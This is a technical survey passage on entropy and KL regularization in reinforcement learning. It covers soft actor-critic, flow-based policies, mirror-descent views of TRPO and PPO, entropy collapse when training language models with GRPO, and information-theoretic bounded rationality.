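Haarnoja and colleagues tested the original version of soft actor-critic on six simulated robot tasks with 3 to 21 action components, using five random seeds for each. It roughly matched DDPG, PPO and TD3 on the easier tasks and clearly beat them on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress on the four-legged Ant or on either humanoid. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than soft actor-critic and with worse final results. The later version of soft actor-critic also learned to control a real four-legged robot and a robotic hand.

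The 2018 ablation, which removed parts of the algorithm to see what they contributed, suggests that entropy contributes much less than these comparisons imply. Haarnoja and colleagues built a variant with a deterministic policy, fixed exploration noise and no entropy terms. It learned all six tasks and performed about as well as the full algorithm on all but the 21-component humanoid. On that task the full algorithm learned fastest, and its five runs were much more consistent.

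The variant closely resembles DDPG but has two critics and a few smaller changes. It learned the three tasks on which DDPG failed, so most of the gain over DDPG on those tasks must have come from something other than entropy. The second critic probably accounts for much of it, as Haarnoja and colleagues found that it sped up training significantly, especially on harder tasks. Even soft actor-critic's advantage over the variant on the hardest humanoid task can't be credited to the entropy bonus alone, because the variant also lacked learned randomness.

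Later comparisons with TD3 are mixed too. *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 11,380 for soft actor-critic and 7,942 for TD3 on HalfCheetah, a running robot. On Humanoid, soft actor-critic scored 4,623 and TD3 scored 5,824.

### Flow and diffusion policies

A Gaussian actor has only one peak, so it can't represent both good routes around the obstacle in the MPPI example. Soft actor-critic tends to pick one side because its KL divergence heavily penalizes probability on actions that the target makes very unlikely. This is safer than averaging the two routes, but the agent stops exploring the other side.

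Diffusion policies can represent several peaks. They start from random noise and refine it into an action, often with about 20 passes through a network. Flow policies move the noise along a learned velocity field v, and recent versions need only one or two passes. Both are difficult to train for the maximum entropy objective for two reasons. The usual training method requires samples from the target distribution, here exp(Q/λ)/Z, and the critic requires the log-probability of each action to calculate entropy.

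In *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) solve the sampling difficulty by drawing actions from the current policy and weighting each by exp(Q/λ)/π(a|s). The unknown constant Z doesn't affect which policy is best, so they can leave it out. Their bound on the squared error shrinks like 1/√N with N samples, but grows exponentially with a Rényi divergence between the target and the sampling distribution. The method therefore works best when each update changes the policy only a little.

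For the entropy, one can track how the flow stretches the space of actions. Where the flow spreads actions apart, their density falls. If a₀ is the initial noise and a₁ the final action, then

log π(a₁|s) = log p₀(a₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂v/∂a) dt

where p₀ is the noise density and the trace measures the rate of spreading. Computing this integral accurately at every update is expensive, and methods from 2026 reduce the cost in different ways.

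FLAME-M, a variant of Li and colleagues' FLAME method, generates each action in one step but uses five steps to estimate the action's probability during training. Using n steps instead of one reduces the leading error in the log-probability by a factor of n. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (Dong, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) trains an extra network to predict the average spreading rate. The network adds about 5% to the training time, and removing it reduced performance.

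In *Drift, Then Spread*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid calculating probabilities. Their method, DriftSpread, moves the actor's actions a small step η up the slope of Q, then trains the actor to match the distribution of those actions after adding noise with variance 2λη. For a fixed critic and perfect training, Luo and colleagues prove that repeating this brings the actor's distribution to exp(Q/λ)/Z in the limit of small steps and long training. The critic leaves out the entropy bonus, so the agent gets no credit for randomness at later steps. In this respect DriftSpread is closer to the rival model of taxi drivers than to Ziebart's.

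| Method | Entropy | Passes per action | Time per action | Comparison on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME-M | Five-step estimate | 1 | 0.085 ms | Soft actor-critic 0.037 ms, the 20-pass diffusion policy SDAC 0.884 ms |
| Mean Flow Policy Optimization | Extra network | 2 | 0.46 ms | Soft actor-critic 0.15 ms, 20-pass diffusion policies 1.06–1.68 ms |
| DriftSpread | Added noise, no estimate | 1 | 0.15 ms | Mean Flow Policy Optimization 0.36 ms |

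The clearest gain is in the variety of behavior. Li and colleagues trained agents to reach any of four equally good goals. The full FLAME method reached all four, while soft actor-critic and FLAME without its entropy term each settled on one, so variety in this task required both a flexible actor and an entropy bonus.

The gain in reward depends on the task. FLAME-R, a variant that estimates entropy more rigorously, scored 6,987 on Humanoid, compared with 4,623 for soft actor-critic. On HalfCheetah it scored 11,945 compared with 11,380, a difference close to the variation between runs. Some of the baselines may also have had unsuitable settings, since soft actor-critic scored −67 on Reacher, a simple arm task on which nearly every other method scored between −3 and −8.

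In October 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that DriftSpread had the highest combined score among 14 methods on five simulated robots. It had the best average late in training on two of the robots and was competitive on the other three. They gave every method the same batch size, network capacity and number of updates per environment step, which makes the comparison more convincing.

Training these policies still takes longer than training a Gaussian one. In Li and colleagues' tests, soft actor-critic trained in 26 minutes, FLAME-R in 72 and FLAME-M in 107.

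### The bias that remains

A perfectly trained soft actor-critic maximizes reward plus λ times entropy, so it will usually earn less reward than a policy trained for reward alone. With k possible actions, the entropy bonus is at most λ log k per step, so the loss in total discounted reward is at most λ log k/(1−γ). With four actions, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 14, compared with a total of 100 for a reward of 1 at every step. The bound reaches zero only when λ does, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

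If reward is all that matters, λ has to shrink during training. Haarnoja and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.001 over 20 training epochs when fine-tuning with soft Q-learning. Lowering it too early reduces exploration. Automatic tuning alone doesn't solve the problem, because it holds the policy's entropy near the target throughout training.

Practitioners often reduce the policy's randomness only after training. Soft actor-critic then takes the mean action, which earned more reward in the 2018 tests. Dong and colleagues generate several candidate actions and take the one with the highest Q-value. Neither choice removes the bias completely, because the critics' learned values include future entropy. On some tasks, this leads soft actor-critic to learn the wrong action. Trust-region and mirror-descent methods can avoid this bias by limiting or penalizing distance from the previous policy,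 because that distance is zero once the policy stops changing.

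## Policy optimization with entropy and KL terms

An entropy bonus, a KL penalty to the previous policy and a KL penalty to a fixed base policy lead to different policies, and only the last keeps the agent near a chosen starting point. The two KL penalties are easy to confuse because their formulas differ only in the second distribution. Both also resemble an entropy bonus, and many algorithms combine two of the three terms.

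### Where each term leads

In a one-step problem with rewards r and temperature λ, the solutions are:

| Term | Solution or update | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | π ∝ exp(r/λ) | Softmax, whatever the starting policy |
| KL penalty to a fixed base policy p | π ∝ p exp(r/λ) | Exponential tilt of p |
| KL penalty to the previous policy π_k | π_{k+1} ∝ π_k exp(r/λ) | Best action that the starting policy allows |

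The update in the last row multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/λ) every round. After k rounds from a starting policy p, the result is proportional to p exp(kr/λ), which is the fixed-base solution at temperature λ/k. The agent therefore cools toward maximization even though λ never changes. In the three-action example, with rewards 0, 1 and 3 and λ = 1, this happens within five rounds:

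| Round | Policy | Expected reward | KL from previous policy | KL from starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.900, 0.090, 0.010) | 0.12 | – | 0 |
| 1 | (0.669, 0.182, 0.149) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | (0.161, 0.119, 0.720) | 2.28 | 0.85 | 2.84 |
| 3 | (0.011, 0.022, 0.968) | 2.92 | 0.22 | 4.35 |
| 4 | (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) | 2.99 | 0.02 | 4.57 |
| 5 | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) | 3.00 | 0.00 | 4.60 |

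By round 5 the penalty is almost zero, although the agent's policy is about as far from its starting policy as it can get. If the penalty had been measured from the fixed base policy, the agent would have stayed at the round 1 policy however long training lasted. If the third action's true reward is −3, as in the earlier example of a mistaken reward, the average true reward falls to almost −3.

When an algorithm combines terms, the penalty to the previous policy affects the speed of learning and the other term determines the destination. Suppose the agent receives an entropy bonus with weight τ and pays a KL penalty to the previous policy with weight λ. The update is then

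π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(λ/(λ+τ)) exp(r/(λ+τ))

and it stops changing only at π ∝ exp(r/τ), which doesn't contain λ.

### The mirror-descent account

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to sequential problems. They describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to each state-action pair. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so finding the best policy is a linear program. Mirror descent, a standard method for such problems, maximizes the objective in each round minus a penalty for distance from the current solution. The distance can be a KL divergence.

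TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a widely used algorithm from 2015, approximates this method. Let the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) be how much better an action is than the current policy's average in that state. With exact values, and with a penalty in place of TRPO's hard limit on KL divergence, the update is

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ)

Neu and colleagues noticed that this is identical to a 2009 algorithm that was already known to approach the best policy. TRPO's inventors had claimed only that its policies keep improving, which does not rule out stalling at a poor one.

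*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) gives a short argument for convergence. In a one-step problem, the new policy's shortfall in reward is at most λ times the decrease in KL(π*‖π_k) during that round, where π* is the best policy. The decreases can't add up to more than the initial divergence, which in the example is log 100, or 4.6 nats. With λ = 1, the shortfalls over all rounds therefore total at most 4.6, and the actual total is about 3.2. In sequential problems with exact updates, the average shortfall over K rounds likewise shrinks at least as fast as 1/K.

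Geist and colleagues also extend the theory beyond entropy by subtracting a general function Ω(π) from the ordinary Bellman equation. For any strongly convex Ω, the backup is still a contraction and there is a unique optimal policy. Negative entropy gives the usual softmax, while a choice based on Tsallis entropy can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero.

Entropy bonuses have weaker guarantees in some popular algorithms. A3C, an actor-critic method from 2016, leaves future entropy out of its advantages and weights states by how often the previous policy visited them. Neu and colleagues point out that its objective therefore changes from round to round, and they believe the algorithm does not converge in general. Optimizing the full entropy-regularized objective and gradually reducing the weight on entropy would restore the convergence guarantee.

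One experiment compared several methods on a grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, where the agent had to learn the effects of its actions. With strong regularization, every method did poorly. With very weak regularization, the methods reached only the reward of 50. At intermediate strengths, most methods sometimes found the 200, but the one with a fixed uniform base policy and a fixed temperature never did. These results come from one small grid, and the fixed method's failure to find the 200 is a defect only if the reward is correct.

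### Averaging out errors in value estimates

A penalty to the previous policy has another benefit when value estimates are noisy. If the agent estimates Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_k in successive rounds, the update gives

π_k ∝ p exp((Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_k)/λ)

The policy depends on the average of all the estimates so far, whereas ordinary value iteration uses only the latest one. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the error in an average of 100 estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1.

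In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a performance bound. In the bound, errors average out instead of accumulating, and their effect grows in proportion to the horizon 1/(1−γ), not its square. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 instead of 10,000. According to the NeurIPS *Meta Review* (2020) of the paper, the penalty also ensures convergence when errors are independent and average to zero, a guarantee that standard approximate dynamic programming lacks. Some of the assumptions fail for neural networks, so Vieillard and colleagues added extensive experiments.

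With a fixed entropy bonus, the error bounds that Geist and colleagues derived are the same as for unregularized methods. Averaging also doesn't help against an error that recurs every round. If the reward for an action is too high, every estimate of its value is too high as well, and the updates converge on that action.

### Policy gradients and soft Q-learning

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to its estimated advantage, or lowering it if the advantage is negative. Soft Q-learning instead adjusts value estimates and derives the policy from them. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) showed in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that the two methods can make the same update on average.

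Any set of soft Q-values can be written as Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s). Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error ½(Q(s,a) − y)², where the target y = r + γV(s′) stays fixed during the update. Let δ = y − λ log π(a|s) − V(s) be the remaining error. The update then moves the network's weights in the direction

λ δ ∇log π(a|s) + δ ∇V(s)

The term with ∇log π, averaged over actions drawn from π, is λ times the policy gradient for an objective that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. The term with ∇V is the usual step for fitting a value function. Replacing log π with log(π/p) in the same calculation gives the corresponding result for a KL penalty to a base policy p. The match requires actions sampled from the current policy, so it doesn't hold exactly for an algorithm that learns from old data, such as soft actor-critic.

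### TRPO, MPO and PPO

TRPO and MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimization) both limit how far the policy moves from the previous one, and estimate values without including the KL term. TRPO trains the policy network to increase expected advantage within a limit on KL divergence. MPO, which comes from the expectation–maximization view of control, first computes the exponential tilt of the previous policy, then trains the network to match it.

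PPO replaces the KL term with a simpler rule. Let ρ be the density ratio π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), where π_old is the policy that collected the latest batch of data. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε_low, 1+ε_high) A )

where clip(·) moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. With the common setting of 0.2 for both limits, an action with a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. An action with a negative advantage gets no further push downward once its probability has fallen by 20%.

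Clipping thus acts as a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. It doesn't limit the total distance from the starting policy, because π_old changes with every batch. Even if no update exceeded the 20% limit, an action with a probability of 1% could reach 95% in 25 batches.

### Entropy collapse in language models

PPO's clipping rule is now common in training language models to reason. The state is the text so far, and each action is a token (a word or part of one). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer, typically to a math problem. A popular algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to each question. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, sometimes rescaled.

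During this training the model's entropy often drops close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 math problems and tested it on five math benchmarks, one coding benchmark and one instruction-following benchmark. The model's entropy was about 0.37 per token before training. The table gives mean accuracy over 64 attempts and pass@64, the percentage of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. Except where noted, they used each batch of data for four updates.

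| Training | Entropy | Math, mean accuracy | Math, pass@64 | Other tasks, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 |
| GRPO, both limits 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 19.0 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 |
| ε_high raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 18.6 |
| ε_low raised to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 | 19.8 |
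| Only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 19.6 |
| Only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 18.7 |

Under the mirror-descent account, some entropy is lost because repeated updates approach maximization. Exact updates keep the relative probabilities of equally correct responses, so the final policy can still produce varied responses. But real training uses only a few sampled responses. A likely token is sampled more often, and if its response is correct, the update raises the token's probability and lowers that of the alternatives. Jin and colleagues identify these positive-advantage tokens as the main cause of entropy collapse, and the last two rows of the table support this finding. Less varied training data also led to lower entropy.

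Entropy collapse can stop a model from learning. Shen (2025) proves in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* that, for softmax policies, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. An almost deterministic model keeps producing the same response, so it has nothing to compare that response with. Jin and colleagues found that collapse also made the model overconfident, with a smaller gap between the probabilities it gave to correct and incorrect responses. A negative entropy bonus made this worse, and a positive one reduced it.

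### Entropy bonuses over a large vocabulary

An entropy bonus, the obvious remedy, has a small measured benefit. Shen compared GRPO with and without one on six math benchmarks. The average score was 45.0% without the bonus and 45.2% with it for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 61.6% and 62.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the Qwen test, after about 175 steps, entropy was largely gone without the bonus and began to fluctuate sharply with it. Both scores stopped improving at about that time.

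An entropy bonus pulls the policy toward a uniform choice among all tokens, and nearly all of them are wrong in any given context. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the good action more than 99.9% of the time if there are four actions, but only 18% of the time if there are 100,000. Shen's general bound on the bias for responses of H tokens is

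λ ( H log|𝒜| − log M )

where |𝒜| is the vocabulary size and M is the number of optimal responses. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the first part alone is 11,500λ. A designer who wants this worst-case bias to stay below a reward of 1 may need a λ so small that the bonus has little effect. In a simulated problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when there were five or fewer.

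Shen's alternative leaves the least likely tokens out of the entropy calculation and adjusts the weight of the bonus during training. It raised the two averages to 46.8% and 64.4%. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Shen chose each method's checkpoint with the highest average test score. The idea still fits the theory, since ignoring tokens that are unlikely under the pretrained model reintroduces some of the information that a base policy would supply.

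### How clipping changes entropy

Clipping limits relative changes in probability, so it affects rare and common tokens differently. If the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 never can, because its probability would have to exceed 1. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts increases in the probability of rare tokens that turned out well, which lowers entropy. The lower limit keeps the probability of rare tokens from falling further, which raises entropy.

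Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove both effects for a simplified model in which one token has most of the probability. This assumption is often realistic. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps.

They then trained models on random rewards, which contain nothing to learn. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Clipping must be partly responsible, since entropy rose when they removed the upper limit and kept the lower one. With real rewards, entropy fell even without the upper limit, so the reward also contributes to collapse.

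Removing the upper limit during math training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised average pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5%, while mean accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit instead reduced the scores to 50.2% and 35.6%. These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 1 to 5 points. Jin and colleagues found effects in the same direction. Raising ε_high to 0.28, which the DAPO training recipe had popularized, increased entropy from 0.018 to 0.539, and raising ε_low slightly reduced it.

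### Does entropy predict performance?

Researchers disagree about whether a model has to lose entropy to improve. Park and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues (2025), who treat lost entropy as necessary for better performance. Jin and colleagues present a counterexample in which an adaptive bonus kept entropy near its original level while accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition, kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for plain GRPO.

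Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Park and colleagues found that, across 15 combinations of clipping limits, entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 on grade-school math problems but had no clear relation to mean accuracy. Jin and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern. Entropy varies by a factor of 60 among the trained models while mean accuracy in math stays between 42% and 45%, and the three models with the lowest entropy have the lowest pass@64.

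The relationship between entropy and accuracy also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues found that the rank correlation between entropy and mean accuracy during training was +0.42 on AIME 2024, +0.05 on AIME 2025, +0.63 on instruction following and −0.89 on coding. Entropy is therefore not a general substitute for test scores. Higher entropy seems most useful when someone will sample many answers and can check which are right. All these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to much larger models.

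### Dropping the fixed reference model

Many training runs for reasoning models also omit the KL penalty to the original model, called the reference model. The training objectives that Shen and Park and colleagues set out contain no such term. One reason is that a program that compares answers with known solutions is harder to exploit than a learned judge, so developers have less need to keep the trained model close to the original. Omitting the penalty also saves the memory and computing time needed to run the reference model on every response.

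Another reason is that reasoning training is supposed to change the model a lot. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the exact KL-penalized solution multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.2, the success rate on a problem that the original model solves once in 1,000 attempts rises only to 13%. A much smaller λ removes this limit in theory, but training also changes the network's style and the length of its reasoning, and the KL term penalizes these changes too. A divergence from the reference of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 500 nats over 5,000 tokens. At λ = 0.001, the resulting penalty is 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

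Without the penalty, clipping still restrains each update, but the objective no longer discourages the model from moving far from the original over many updates. Some developers keep the penalty for stability. ProRL, a 2025 method for unusually long training runs, combines it with a higher ε_high to prevent entropy from collapsing.

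## Bounded rationality as a cost on information

Engineers mostly add entropy and KL terms because the resulting agents explore better or train more stably. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun interpret the KL term as a penalty on deliberation. In their theory, a decision-maker starts with habits, represented by a base policy, and the penalty grows with each nat by which deliberation changes that policy. The theory belongs to the study of bounded rationality, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In the 1950s, Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

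### Why the cost is logarithmic

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with the cost of ruling options out. Suppose a decision-maker has narrowed the options to a set B and now narrows them further, to the part of B that also lies in A. Call the cost of this step ρ(A|B). They assume that:

- The cost depends only on the conditional probability, so ρ(A|B) = f(p(A|B)).
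- Narrowing the options in two steps costs the same in total as doing it in one.
- Reaching a less probable set costs more.

If the two steps have probabilities x and y, the combined step has probability xy, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only monotonic functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, which gives

ρ(A|B) = −λ log p(A|B)

Picking one of eight equally likely options therefore incurs a penalty of λ log 8, the same total as halving the options three times at λ log 2 each.

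Ortega and Braun derive a policy from this cost by giving each action a potential, which under the base policy is −λ log p(a) plus a constant. They assume that a reward r(a) lowers the action's potential by r(a). The new probabilities are then proportional to p(a) exp(r(a)/λ), the exponential tilt, and this policy maximizes the free energy. The axioms determine the logarithm, but the tilt also depends on the assumption that reward and effort share a unit and can be subtracted from each other.

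Ortega and Braun also give a physical motivation. Compressing a one-molecule gas into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature T takes −kT log p of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. They apply the same formula to setting a coin, a door or a train to a chosen position, with more work per nat for heavier objects.

Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, note that the KL term, which some researchers treat as an exploration bonus, can also represent a processing cost. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) distinguishes between the free energy that comes from processing limits and the free energy in active inference.

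### What a decision problem is worth

The optimal free energy is also the problem's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that would be worth as much to the agent as facing the decision. With the inverse temperature β = 1/λ, it is

V = (1/β) log E_p[exp(βr)]

For the earlier example with three actions and rewards 0, 1 and 3, this gives:

| β | −∞ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
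| Certainty equivalent | 0 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 2.54 | 3 |

At β = 0 the agent can't deliberate and follows its habits, and at β = ∞ it can deliberate without limit. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), an economic version of the theory, treats the textbook utility maximizer as the β = ∞ limit. A negative β favors bad outcomes, which makes little sense for the agent's own choices but can represent pessimism about events it doesn't control. Even at positive β, the optimization is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary, as Ortega and Lee (2014) show in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*.

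An agent choosing between decision problems should compare their certainty equivalents rather than their expected rewards. Suppose λ = 1 and a problem offers the agent two actions, equally likely under its prior policy, with rewards 0 and 2. The agent would earn 1.76 on average, but subtracting the KL penalty of 0.33 for deliberation leaves a certainty equivalent of 1.43, so it should prefer a guaranteed reward of 1.6. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) derives this rule from the fact that KL penalties add up across steps.

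### Deliberation as repeated sampling

If a bounded agent had to calculate the best trade-off between reward and effort before acting, it would face a harder problem than a perfect maximizer does. Ortega and Braun avoid this by letting the agent search at random, without reasoning about its own limits. The free energy then describes the agent's behavior, but the agent does not calculate it.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a search of this kind, known as rejection sampling. The agent draws an action from the base policy and accepts it with probability

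exp((r(a) − T)/λ)

where the target T is at least as high as the best reward. If it rejects the action, it draws again. Each draw produces an accepted action a with probability p(a) exp((r(a) − T)/λ). Summing over actions gives the total chance of acceptance, Z exp(−T/λ), where Z = E_p[exp(r/λ)]. Dividing the one by the other cancels T and leaves the exponential tilt. The agent never has to compute Z or compare all its actions.

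The expected number of draws is 1 divided by the chance of acceptance, or exp(T/λ)/Z. In the three-action example, the numbers are:

| λ | KL from base (nats) | exp(KL) | Expected draws, T = 3 | Expected draws, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 40.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 17.1 | 72.0 | 532 |
| 0.1 | 4.61 | 100 | 100 | 2.2 million |

When the target equals the best reward, the expected number of draws is the density ratio of the best action. It can't exceed 100 here, because the best action comes up once in 100 draws on average and the agent always accepts it. But to set the target this way, the agent must know the best reward in advance. If it sets the target even slightly too high, the expected number of draws grows exponentially as λ falls.

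The table also shows that KL divergence is a poor predictor of the number of draws. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, prove only that exp(KL) is a lower bound on that number. At λ = 1 the bound is 1.4 draws, but the procedure needs about 15.

A simpler search draws a fixed number of options and keeps the best. Ortega and Braun illustrate it with an urn of balls numbered from 1 to 10, in which high numbers are rare. Each extra draw improves the expected maximum by less than the one before. If 0.02 is subtracted for each draw, the expected net value is highest at about 35 draws.

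They also prove that the gap between this search and an exponential tilt shrinks exponentially as the number of draws and β increase together. This result is weak because both then choose the best option almost every time. With few draws, they can differ a lot. In the three-action example, keeping the best of 15 draws earns 1.07 on average, while rejection sampling at λ = 1 uses about the same number of draws and earns 0.63. The tilt is the best policy when the objective penalizes KL divergence, but it may waste effort when the objective penalizes the number of draws.

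### How far the agent falls short

Economists often model bounded rationality more simply, with an agent that accepts any action within ε of the best. Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, connect the two models with a short proof. Let a* be the best action and r* its reward. Since Z is a sum of positive terms, it is at least p(a*) exp(r*/λ). The expected reward is at least the free energy λ log Z, because the KL penalty is never negative. It follows that

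expected reward ≥ r* − λ log(1/p(a*))

The shortfall ε is thus at most λ times the information needed to single out the best action. With k equally likely actions, the shortfall is at most λ log k.

In the three-action example, the bound guarantees an average reward of 2.54 at λ = 0.1 and 0.70 at λ = 0.5, compared with actual averages of 3.00 and 2.28. At λ = 1 the bound is negative, which is uninformative because the worst reward is 0. The guarantee also applies only to the average, and a single choice can fall short by much more than ε because the tilted policy gives some probability to every action that the base policy allows.

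Braun and Ortega also consider an opponent who removes some actions after the agent has fixed its probabilities. A deterministic agent has no plan left if its chosen action is removed. The tilted policy, restricted to the remaining actions, is still a tilt of the base policy. Its average reward is therefore within λ log(1/p(a)) of the reward of a, the best remaining action.

### Decision trees with several temperatures

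A plan contains choices by the agent and chance events in the world, and there is no reason to give both the same temperature. Ortega and colleagues assign each node of a decision tree its own β. Working backward from the end, the value of a node is

V = (1/β) log Σ_x p(x) exp( β[ r(x) + V(x) ] )

where x runs over the node's branches. At a choice node, p is the agent's base policy. At a chance node, it is the agent's model of the world.

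If temperatures change, rewards must also be rescaled to keep behavior the same. For example, if β doubles at a node, the differences between the values of its branches must be halved.

Known methods correspond to particular settings. The last column gives the value of the earlier gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise.

| β at choices | β at chance events | Method | Value of gamble |
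|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | KL control | 5.40 |
| 1 | 0 | Soft Bellman equation with a base policy | 0.10 |
| ∞ | 0 | Ordinary maximization of expected reward | 0.10 |
| ∞ | −1 | Risk-averse control | 0.01 |
| ∞ | −∞ | Planning for the worst case | 0 |

KL control's optimism about chance events therefore comes from applying the agent's own β to them. Levine's fix amounts to setting β to 0 for those events.

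Braun and Ortega's sampling procedure explains the optimism. Let β_c be the inverse temperature at choices and β_w the one at chance events. After drawing an action, the agent simulates β_c/β_w outcomes and accepts the action only if every outcome passes its own random test. If both inverse temperatures are 1, the agent judges the gamble by a single simulated outcome, and a lucky win is enough for acceptance. Lowering β_w to 0.1 means that ten outcomes have to pass, and the gamble's value falls from 5.40 to 0.17. As the number of simulations goes to infinity, the value approaches the true average of 0.10.

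### Habits that fit the world

So far the base policy has been given. An agent that faces many situations w could instead choose the single base policy that saves it the most effort on average. Genewein and colleagues show that the best choice is the agent's own average behavior:

p(a) = Σ_w P(w) π(a|w)

The average KL penalty then becomes the mutual information I(W;A), which measures how much the agent's action reveals about the situation. The agent maximizes expected reward minus λI(W;A).

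This is the central problem of rate–distortion theory, Claude Shannon's account of how much quality a signal must lose when it passes through a channel of limited capacity. Here the situation is the input, the action is the output and lost reward is the distortion. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves the problem by repeatedly tilting the current base policy for every situation, then replacing the base policy with the average of the results.

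Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients have condition A, the rest have condition B, and the right treatment earns a reward of 1. At λ = 0.25, an agent with a uniform base policy treats 98.2% of patients correctly and uses 0.60 nats of information. With the optimal base policy, which gives treatment A a probability of 91%, the agent is just as accurate overall but uses only 0.23 nats. Its errors then fall mostly on patients with condition B, only 84% of whom get the right treatment. Above λ ≈ 0.46, the agent gives everyone treatment A without examining them.

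Gottwald and Braun find the same pattern in a simulation with 20 situations, each with its own correct action. When resources are scarce, the optimal base policy covers only the correct actions for the most common situations. If the agent has to learn how common each situation is, the optimal base policy comes from ordinary Bayesian inference on the situations it has seen.

Treating different situations alike is a simple form of abstraction. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it with a shop that sees what a customer has bought and recommends something else. The ideal item earns 3, the bestseller in the right category 2.2, and the bestseller in the right super-category, such as food, 1.6. If the 13 possible purchases are equally likely, and the shop uses one level of detail throughout, the trade-off is as follows:

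| Recommendation | Average reward | Information needed (nats) | Best range of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal item | 3.00 | 2.56 | Below 0.67 |
| Category bestseller | 2.20 | 1.38 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Super-category bestseller | 1.60 | 0.69 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Always the food bestseller | 0.86 | 0 | Above 1.07 |

Genewein and colleagues extend this to systems with several parts. In one design, a perception stage passes a summary to an action stage that receives no other input. The best summary keeps the distinctions that affect reward, even if it describes the world less accurately.

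In another design, an upper level chooses a group of actions X, and a lower level chooses an action A within the group. The system maximizes expected reward minus λ₁I(W;X) − λ₂I(W;A|X). If λ₁ = λ₂, the hierarchy does not reduce the information penalty, because I(W;X) + I(W;A|X) is at least I(W;A). The hierarchy helps when the upper level has a smaller penalty weight (λ₁ < λ₂), or when no single part has enough capacity for the whole decision.

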